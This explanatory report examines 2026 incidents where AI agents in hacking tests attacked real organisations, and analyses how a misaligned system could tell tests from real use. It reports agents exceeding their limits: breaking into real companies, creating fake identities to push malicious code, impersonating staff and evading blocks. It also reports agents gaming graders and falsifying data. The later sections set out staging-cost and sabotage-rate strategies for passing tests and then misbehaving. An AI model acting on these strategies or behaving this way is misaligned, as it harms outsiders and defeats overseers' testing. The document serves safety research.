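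The investigation was only partly independent. METR (2026) explains that OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. They focused on 7 to 13 July and didn't assess OpenAI's own investigation, so most of what is known about the decision to let the June run continue comes from OpenAI.

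The investigators couldn't read everything themselves in six days, so they relied on AI models to analyse it. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a digest of research on AI agents, notes that these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Cotra told Axios that the investigators don't think the AI deceived them but can't confirm this.

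### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. All three involved test environments that the security company Irregular had built.

In each case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test in which the player breaks into a computer to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had left out its usual classifiers and monitoring to measure the models' underlying ability, but the models still had their safety training. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines online, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access.

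The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs it couldn't reach its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

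Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

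The third model, an unreleased prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that its target was real. Anthropic finds it encouraging that its newest model was the one that stopped, but cautions that three incidents aren't an experiment. The caution is warranted because the three models had different tasks and different clues that the targets were real.

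None of the three affected organisations had alerted Anthropic. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It had stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously and check its contractors more rigorously, and it was in talks with METR about an outside review. It thinks clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the incidents.

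### One invented company, several developers

Anthropic's most serious case came from a scenario that Irregular had also given to other developers' models. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data. Its engineers invented a company name and checked that no real company used it, but they missed a little-known website. The instructions gave the models the fictional company's internal addresses. Almost every run stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, a model targeted the real website instead.

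Other sources named some of the other developers. OpenAI said that its models had broken into a real website with the fictional company's name, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The personal blog onyxdigital counts Meta among the four organisations that disclosed incidents between 16 July and 5 August. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Google's Gemini models had also targeted companies in safety tests before October.

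Irregular says the later disclosures describe the same underlying issue that one of its customers made public on 30 July, not separate incidents. If so, counting the affected developers overstates how often tests go wrong, and one contractor's mistake can affect much of the industry at once.

Irregular and Anthropic say that the internet access was a mistake. A source told Axios that the container had internet access to make the test realistic, and that the companies hadn't agreed on exactly how such tests should run. These accounts may be compatible, since one company could have intended the access without the other knowing.

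Irregular disabled the scenario and reviewed its logs. It plans to agree each test's set-up with customers in more detail, check invented names again before every run, and have people review more of what the models do. It also created an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

### AISI's open internet connection

AISI's case began with a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, on which it ran seven models 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and deliberately left the internet connected, so no model had to break out of containment to get online. In 10 of the runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations that AISI hadn't sanctioned. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and most came from a single agent pursuing one plan.

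That agent, a copy of Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, software that anyone can use and propose changes to. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

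The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But the people who dealt with the agent lost some time, and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agent had broken its terms of service.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the 28th. They stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI admits that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute is also building monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and adding checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

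AISI's rate of 10 in 122 runs is much higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but the two aren't comparable. Anthropic's figure includes many runs in which the model probably never had a working route to the internet. AISI's agents had internet access from the start and were given a hard task.

### Epoch AI's website

In the October case, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was testing whether agents would respect restrictions when their task was impossible, rather than measuring their ability as in the other cases. It asked them for the official answers to ten nonexistent problems, supposedly from a real set of mathematics problems called FrontierMath, and told them never to give up. The agents could visit the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that created FrontierMath.

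Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* notes that Epoch AI hasn't verified this. GeekWeek also reports that the safeguards built into Google's developer interface were switched on.

On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's website for administrator logins and restricted records. Epoch AI noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages, and some impersonated Epoch AI employees. Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs then agreed to continue the tests on a copy of the site. Some agents worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one. When Trajectory Labs blocked their access, they found other routes. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events that month and says that the agents accessed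 no private data.

In the final phase, Trajectory Labs cut the agents off from the internet completely. Some still tried to disable a fake device that appeared to be blocking their access. The company suspended all its tests on 2 November. Tom's Hardware reports that the company admitted it should have asked Epoch AI's permission first and used more protections, and that it now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to hacking. Google knew about the results, but Punto Informatico could not say in *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* whether Google had improved its protections.

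### Watching a test as it runs

No one discovered these incidents by watching the tests themselves. General security software alerted OpenAI and AISI, Anthropic found its cases months later by rereading old transcripts, and Epoch AI noticed the traffic to its own website.

Hacking tests are hard to monitor, according to Irregular, because ordinary security software looks for attacks and the models are supposed to attack, so the software flags almost everything they do. A monitor has to know which targets belong to the exercise. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and it often has only two or three days to run thousands of simulations. OpenAI doesn't explain why its staff let the June run continue, but they may have thought the hacking looked normal for a hacking test.

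This is partly a solvable engineering problem. AISI, OpenAI and Irregular are all adding monitors designed for tests, which should catch models that don't hide what they are doing. A model that tried to hide from its human overseers would be harder to catch, though there was little sign of that in these cases.

### Misconfiguration, or the problem itself

One reading is that people set up the tests badly. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told its models to attack a target and said they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents. Of the six incidents disclosed by early August, onyxdigital found only one in which a model had defeated a security control that was working as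 designed.

The other reading is that the incidents are early instances of the problem described in the last section, where a system capable enough to be worth testing is also capable enough to escape. Cotra said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that the Hugging Face attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get", and according to MINT Research, OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. Several of the models also showed what Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls "genie behavior", presumably after genies who grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

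Misconfiguration accounts well for most of what happened at Irregular. Someone left a connection open and chose an unlucky name, and the models used basic techniques that Irregular thinks most leading models could have used. But misconfiguration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognised that its target was real.

This explanation fits the Hugging Face attack less well. OpenAI did make mistakes, most obviously on 27 June, and a container without a shared package service would have had fewer ways out. But the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so no checklist would have included them. OpenAI followed the usual practice of repairing the service and testing again, but the agents found another flaw within about a day, and the tests ended with the break-in at Hugging Face.

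In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because agents in other runs did the same things when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Trajectory Labs made its task impossible on purpose, which is artificial, but ordinary users will also set impossible tasks by accident and tell their agents to keep trying.

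The second reading seems more accurate for OpenAI's case and the first for Irregular's, but the two are compatible. People will always make some mistakes when they build containers, and a stronger model finds the ones that weaker models missed. Irregular itself expects that better use of existing safeguards may stop being enough as models improve. Misconfiguration can explain how a model reached the internet, but not why an agent created fake identities once there.

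Even on the second reading, the incidents support only part of the argument about superhuman AI. Except at Trajectory Labs, the testers were measuring ability, not whether a safety measure would hold. The tests still challenged the containers, because a capable model had a reason to get past them. But nobody had to run these tests in dangerous conditions to learn what they wanted. OpenAI could have measured the same abilities on machines with no connection to the rest of its network, with some loss of realism. The cases therefore show that testers ran dangerous tests without realising it, but not that an informative test has to be dangerous.

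The models were also not superhuman in general. The agents at OpenAI did things that would be impressive for a team of skilled human hackers, but they attacked Hugging Face because they were mistaken about how a program would grade them. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. A system better than people at everything would presumably make fewer such errors, so we can't infer from these cases how it would behave.

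These tests also don't show models pursuing secret aims. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass their tests. Those agents were still misaligned in the narrow sense, because OpenAI wanted to measure their skill at hacking, not at deceiving a grader. But this misalignment is milder than the kind Yudkowsky worries about, and easier to see, since the agents wrote down what they were doing.

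Finally, the harm was mostly reversible. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, the package registry removed the malicious package, and all the organisations could carry on, although nobody can take back copied data. Some of this was luck. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped an agent from succeeding. In the most serious case, a maintainer read the proposed code and rejected it.

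## How a system can tell a harmless test from a real opportunity

After the incidents of 2026, testers adopted tighter limits on internet access. These should protect outsiders, but they also make tests less like ordinary use, where many AI systems have internet access. A system that knew how developers run their tests could take a working connection as a sign that nobody is testing it.

Researchers with AISI call the underlying problem the safe-to-dangerous shift. Testers who don't trust a system have to limit the harm it can do during a test, but they can't limit it as much in real use, because a system has to be able to affect the world to be useful. The two settings therefore always differ, and a capable system can look for the difference. "Safe" and "dangerous" describe how much harm a system could do in a setting if it tried. A chatbot that recommends films can do little more harm after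 release than during a test, while an agent that runs a company's servers can do far more.

Testers can remove particular giveaways by filling a test with realistic files, starting it from records of real conversations, or having another AI invent plausible responses from the tools the system uses. But they can't give the system as much power to do harm as a real opportunity would without making the test dangerous. The researchers also worry that once a system has been in use for months, the world contains traces of that use, such as news articles about it, and no test before release can include them all.

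Before releasing a system, developers would like to know whether it notices the difference between a test and real use. The direct way is to compare its behaviour in both, but that requires releasing a system they don't yet trust. They could instead build two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. Both have to be harmless, so both are tests, and a system that realised this could behave well in both and still misbehave after release.

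Records of an older model come from real use, but people may give the new model jobs that they never gave the old one. Indirect measures, such as counting how often a system mentions tests in its written reasoning, have the same weakness, because someone has to check them against real use to learn how much they miss. The researchers don't find this surprising. Anyone who could reliably measure how realistic a test seems to a system could keep improving the test until it was convincing, then use it to train bad behaviour away, which would solve a large part of the alignment problem. Their partial answer is to have people play the system and look for differences between tests and real use.

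### Recognising a test and recognising reality

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and deployment awareness is its ability to recognise that a situation is real. A system can have either ability without the other.

A system can have evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests, without deployment awareness, the ability to recognise real use. For example, it might spot nearly every artificial scenario because the moral dilemmas are too neat and the opportunities too convenient, yet never be sure that an ordinary request is genuine, since a tester could have typed the same words. A system can also have some deployment awareness without ever having recognised a test. Suppose a bookkeeping system can't tell invented accounts from those of a real small business, but one day it makes a payment and sees the transaction appear on a public blockchain,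 a shared ledger that a tester would find very hard to fake.

Real models have lacked deployment awareness too. Mythos 5 released its malicious package after persuading itself that the real internet was a simulation. In OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI notes that models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking targets outside their tasks. In these cases, mistaking reality for a simulation made the models more dangerous.

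*Deployment Awareness*, an essay by the computer scientist Vojtěch Kovařík and co-authors, compares two strategies for a system that is deliberately hiding its aims. One is to misbehave unless it notices a test. Even if it notices 99% of tests, a thousand tests still leave about ten chances to catch it. The other is to behave well unless it is confident that the situation is real, which doesn't require recognising any tests. A system that is confident in only 1% of real situations can pass every test and still find opportunities to misbehave after release.

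### What would it cost to stage this?

In *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, Kovařík and his co-authors explain how a system might gain that confidence. They consider a system that is misaligned, plans ahead, is at least as competent as a smart human expert, and knows roughly how its developers train and test it. They ask whether testing before release would catch such a system, without arguing that one is likely.

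The system starts by doing what its developers want while watching for opportunities to advance its own aims, for instance by copying itself to outside computers. It acts on an opportunity only when it has strong evidence, though not necessarily proof, that the opportunity is genuine. To judge this, it estimates how much someone would have had to spend to stage the situation. If nobody likely to be testing it would spend that much, it treats the situation as real.

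Suppose a user claims to control a country's nuclear weapons and asks whether to threaten everyone until they accept the system as their ruler. Typing this takes about a minute, and many more people would type it as a test than could ever mean it, so the system gives a harmless answer. Running a published benchmark that the system remembers from its training is nearly as easy, and might cost a few hundred dollars.

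Now suppose an intelligence agency tells the system to spy on a foreign government and gives it unrestricted internet access and a free choice of targets. To stage this, a tester would have to invent internal documents, passwords and correspondence that agree with one another and with public records. A single mistake can expose the test, and the system can open files at random, so preparing a few convincing ones isn't enough. The system can also try something that a tester couldn't responsibly permit, such as sending spam to strangers, and see whether it works.

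A system with broad internet access could work out a lot about its situation. Testers who wanted to lie to it about the date, for example, would have to change more than the calendar, because shops advertise Christmas presents in December and some websites publish records of the time that outsiders can verify. If the system sees a large amount of consistent internal data from one company, it can infer that either the situation is real or the company approved the test.

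Developers build capable systems to use them, so such situations will come up. A system that helps an AI company develop its next model will see the company's code, research notes and messages between colleagues. A system that expects this access can plan from the beginning to wait for it. Kovařík and his co-authors conclude that testing before release, by itself, gives no assurance about what such a system would do with a real opportunity.

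They claim that the most important situations are usually too expensive to stage, but call this a conjecture because nobody has a formal theory of how the cost grows with a task's complexity. The claim seems right for an outside tester but less clearly right for the AI company, which already has the code and messages and can cheaply run a test with them. They accept this and consider such tests the most promising countermeasure.

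Being able to send spam to strangers distinguishes real use from a test only if testers never allow it. In 2026, AISI's testers let its agents contact real people, and Irregular's testers did so by mistake. A system that reasoned "no tester would allow this" would have been wrong in both cases. Testers shouldn't repeat these accidents to keep systems uncertain, and as such accidents become rarer, the inference becomes more reliable.

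### Testing as a game

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) put part of the argument mathematically in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They imagine a company that tests an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tasks. If the company finds no deliberately planted security flaws, it releases the assistant, which then does 10,000 real tasks. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned.

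How much a pass shows depends on whether the assistant can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a misaligned assistant plants flaws in a random 1% of its tasks in both settings. Its chance of passing all thousand tests is 0.99^1000, or less than 1 in 20,000, so a pass would make misalignment very unlikely. But if it can always distinguish tests from real use, it will plant no flaws during the tests and as many as it likes afterwards. A pass then gives the company no evidence about the assistant's aims, and the chance of misalignment stays at 50%.

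If the assistant can't distinguish them at all, and doesn't remember earlier tasks, it has to choose one rate of sabotage, p, for every task. A higher rate means more flaws after release but a lower chance of being released. Suppose that it cares only about the flaws it plants in real use. It will then choose the rate that maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

where the first part is its chance of passing every test and the second is the number of flaws it expects to plant if it passes. The best rate is 1 in 1,001. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing, after which it plants about ten flaws in 10,000 tasks. If it does pass, the company should lower its estimate of misalignment from 50% to about 27%. That is much less reassuring than 1 in 20,000, but the tests have still caught most misaligned assistants and restrained the others.

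Under the paper's formula, if the assistant gets even a thousandth as much value from an honest real task as from a sabotaged one, its best rate of sabotage is zero. It would rather be released and behave well than risk not being released. So tests that are indistinguishable from real use could restrain even a misaligned system.

But occasional clues can undo this. Suppose tests never give themselves away, but some real tasks contain unmistakable evidence that they are real. The assistant can't plant flaws in ordinary-looking tasks without risking discovery, so it may do better to wait for that evidence. By the same arithmetic, waiting becomes its best plan once slightly more than one real task in 1,001 contains such evidence. If 1% do, it gets about a hundred safe opportunities. It passes every test, and running more tests only makes waiting more attractive.

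Clues that appear only in tests have a different effect. If most tests contain such clues, a task without them is probably real, so the assistant has a reason to sabotage it. But some tasks without clues will still be tests, and running more tests can improve the chance of catching the assistant. This is why evaluation awareness is less of a problem in the model than deployment awareness.

Kovařík and colleagues present these models as simplified illustrations and warn against treating results about a model as results about the world. Their simpler versions also assume that the company recognises every planted flaw. If the assistant can make sabotage look like an honest mistake, even a perfectly realistic test won't detect it. The severity of the harm also matters. The company might be able to tolerate ten security flaws but not one successful takeover of its systems, in which case a low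 rate of misbehaviour would offer little reassurance.

### How often models recognise tests

Researchers have mostly measured how well models recognise tests. No measurement so far shows whether a model could recognise the rare, expensive situations in this argument.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and measured whether nine leading models could tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for the same ability, reports that the best AUC (area under the curve) in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

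That is a high score, and agents are the systems that can do the most damage. But a model that can sort transcripts when researchers ask it to might not consider whether it is being tested while it is working. AUC also measures average ability across all the transcripts, whereas a cautious misaligned system needs to recognize a few real situations with near-certainty. A model could do this even with a mediocre AUC, or fail to despite a high one.

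Other researchers study the models' internal activity with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from that activity. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that such probes could separate tests from real use in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model, and that they classified existing deception tests as test-like. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the distinction in all six models it covers, with AUC scores above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. Probe results show that a model's activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

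The most common way to measure whether a model suspects a test is to count how often its written reasoning mentions the possibility. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says such mentions were rare at first, appearing in perhaps 1–2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that in another model the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run. In separate training meant to reduce scheming, the rate went up even though researchers had removed the examples that mentioned tests.

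In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's report. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had no comparable figure for Astra's direct predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it couldn't read Sol's reasoning. The trade site Forkast reports an earlier Apollo comparison in which the rate was 16% for Sol and 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, a version saved during training. Because Apollo's two figures for GPT-5.5 differ so much, rates from different reports shouldn't be compared.

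In the same tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence of whether Astra was aligned, because the model showed so much awareness of testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions another case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model for this reason.

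OpenAI got much lower rates from a more realistic set-up. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and Sol redo the last step while another AI simulated the responses from their tools. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

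OpenAI also had Sol try to identify the real run in pairs of one real and one simulated run. Sol chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect. This is fairly close, but Astra is more capable than Sol and may notice flaws that Sol misses.

All these rates probably underestimate recognition, because a model can notice a test without writing that down. *EvalDetectBench* reports that models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about another language model, includes the same caution in its own measurement. Written reasoning may also become less informative if models can control how they write it. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule for writing their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters,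 Astra followed it in 60.9% of passages of a given length, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model that notices a test may not change its behaviour. The evidence that models behave differently during tests is more mixed than the evidence that they notice them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between when they had reason to think they were being watched and when they did not. Another cited study found that voicing awareness of a test had little effect on behaviour.

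Apollo's experiments suggest a larger effect in some models. Hobbhahn describes removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning and letting it continue, after which it misbehaved covertly more often. When the researchers inserted such mentions, it misbehaved less. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed only the reasoning. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by contrast, reports that GPT-5 misbehaved less in samples where it voiced awareness of being tested, but Apollo traced this link to differences between the test scenarios.

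A newer model may respond more strongly to being told that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when one added sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one deliberately chosen scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is unlikely to be chance.

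Anthropic's figures leave the size of the effect unclear. In 43% of transcripts from its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that readers don't learn whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic has acknowledged that its measures are imperfect. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

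Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models voiced awareness of a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs.

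The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The tests and real cases were only approximately matched, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that many current models try to do well on whatever they think the test measures, which is different from hiding a long-term plan.

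AISI had a similar problem when testing Astra. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, though other AI models were simulating everything. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew the targets weren't real, the result is weak evidence that it would attack real ones. AISI doesn't yet know whether that was the reason, and is running further experiments.

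### Would a system really wait?

The argument about staging costs applies only to a system that patiently pursues stable aims across many separate conversations. Current models don't seem to do this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their plans down and took risks to pass individual tests. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, but it carried on with its exercise rather than acting on an opportunity it had been waiting for.

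A misaligned system that passes up every doubtful opportunity may also be replaced before a clear one arrives, though it might still be in use somewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol became publicly available in July 2026, and OpenAI began releasing its successor less than two months later. The risk of being replaced gives such a system a reason to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to act during a test. But this is little reassurance if the system expects to work on its own successor, since Kovařík and his co-authors think that work is one of the situations in which it could become confident that an opportunity is real.

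Even a patient system would have reason to fear tests it doesn't recognise. OpenAI's study suggests that models are often unsure whether they are being tested, since they voiced suspicion of a test in between 4.6% and 23.5% of runs in real use. That uncertainty should make a strategic system more careful, as testers want. The argument already allows for this, because it assumes the system behaves well by default. But in some situations the system might be sure enough that it isn't being tested that fear no longer restrains it. How sure it needs to be depends on what it could gain. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that an opportunity is a test, it might decline to steal one password but still try to escape human control permanently.

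A system might not need to tell a test from a real opportunity if it misbehaves rarely enough. *Deployment Awareness* gives the example of a system that misbehaves once in 10,000 interactions, which would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests but would misbehave hundreds of times a day across millions of daily interactions. To do this deliberately, each copy has to arrive at the same low rate without writing the plan where a monitor can read it. That seems hard for current models, although Astra's control over its written reasoning makes it somewhat easier than it was for earlier models.

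The most serious reply to these doubts is that deception doesn't have to be planned. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to prevent fast reproduction by checking the rate during particular periods. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time. Weeds have similarly come to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. If developers keep removing every kind of misbehaviour they can see in tests, they may select for systems that misbehave only elsewhere, whether or not those systems reason about it. This makes coherence less important to the argument. But the organisms had no equivalent of an opportunity to do great harm, so their behaviour doesn't show that such selection produces a system that waits specifically for one.

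### Giving the system the same information in both settings

Testers who can't make their tests perfectly realistic could instead make real use resemble the tests, by limiting what the system can find out in both. If they cut off the internet only during tests, the system has fewer ways to spot mistakes in a test, but it can infer from a working connection after release that the situation is real. If it never has internet access, it can't use the lack of access to recognize a test.

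Developers could also refuse some of the system's requests for information at random in both tests and real use, remove names and dates, or give it only what a task requires. If they can fake only low-resolution video for a test, they could reduce the resolution of the real camera to match. These measures are most promising for narrow work, such as translating documents one at a time without learning who wants them or what happens next. The system sees the same thing whether its translation goes to a reader or, in a test, into a file that nobody uses. This is close to the favourable version of the coding assistant, in which tests both catch and discourage sabotage.

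Restricting a system's information makes it less useful. It can't prepare someone's tax return without knowing their income, or do medical research without medical data. Even a small amount of information creates work for the tester, because the facts have to agree with one another. Ten facts make 45 pairs that could conflict, and a hundred make 4,950. Kovařík and his co-authors are therefore sceptical that restricting information will help in the most important cases. They also expect people to relax the rules when a deadline approaches. If a system received more generous answers in real use than in tests, it would have another clue for telling the two apart.

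Their scepticism seems justified for agents with broad responsibilities, but it is a weaker reason not to restrict narrower systems. A developer could divide a sensitive project into small tasks and give each copy of the system only one. This would make the work slower and more expensive, and companies that didn't do it would have a commercial advantage. The developer would also have to decide which tasks are sensitive, and a harmful step can be hard to recognise apart from the rest of the job.

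Kovařík and his co-authors reject the idea of adding deliberate mistakes to real use so that mistakes no longer reveal a test. Developers can add only the kinds of mistakes they have thought of, and they can't put errors into information that the task depends on, so the system can concentrate on that information. They are more sympathetic to telling the system that tests are expensive, asking it not to investigate whether it is in one, and treating any attempt to do so as a warning sign. But an honest system might still find out by accident while doing its job, and a company in a hurry might ignore the warning. Current models would also set off too many warnings. If mentioning a test counted as a warning sign, Astra would have triggered one in at least two-fifths of Apollo's samples.

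## What red-teaming shows when the red team is weaker than the system

If testers don't trust a system to behave naturally in a test, they can have people attack the safety measure in its place. A security expert who tries to break out of a test container has no reason to hold back, and if she succeeds, nothing dangerous has escaped. Red teams also play malicious outsiders and try to trick the system itself, for example into giving help that its developers trained it to refuse.

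A red team's success is much stronger evidence than its failure. Breaking a safety measure shows that it can be broken, but failing to break it shows for certain only that this team couldn't do so with the skills, tools and time it had.

A failed attack can be weak evidence that a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success. By working harder than the original attackers and adapting to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

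Tests of ability have the same asymmetry. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can show that a system has at least a certain level of ability but can't show that it has no more. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

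If a red team usually finds the flaws that exist, its failure to find one is good evidence that there are none. Companies that hire people to break into their networks can judge how reliable a team is from its record on similar networks. With a superhuman system, the flaws that matter are those that the system would find and people wouldn't, and no human team has a record of finding those.

### Playing the part of the system

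People can stand in for a system of roughly human ability, the case where Yampolskiy thought this kind of test would work. Testers can give them advantages the system won't have. If ten experts with the container's plans and a month to work can't get out, a system about as good as one of them, working for an afternoon without the plans, probably can't either. These advantages act as a safety margin, much as engineers test a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry.

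Once the system is better than the experts, the safety margin shrinks and may disappear, and the testers can't tell when this happens. A chess grandmaster can judge fairly well whether a position is safe against another grandmaster. Her judgment is much less reliable against a modern chess program, which finds moves she wouldn't consider. More time and a few colleagues would help her, but probably not enough.

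Something similar may already be happening in hacking. The specialists who built AISI's Zero Energy range missed a configuration mistake of the kind red teams are supposed to find, and it helped two models get through the range.

How skilled the testers have to be depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say the testers need to be better at drawing out the system's abilities than the criminals or governments who might exploit it, because only the abilities those people can draw out matter. This is difficult but possible, especially if the testers can retrain the model and the attackers can't. But if the threat is that the system will act for itself, the testers have to be at least as good at using its abilities as the system is.

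### Ten thousand clean runs

Testers might hope to make up for a lack of skill by running more tests. If a system fails on each use with some unknown probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with seeing no failures. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

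After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher than that, testers would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures. At 0.03%, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 10,000 runs are too few to rule out 300,000.

Smaller tests can easily miss behaviour that is known to exist. GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 runs of one research task. At that rate, someone who ran the task 100 times would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

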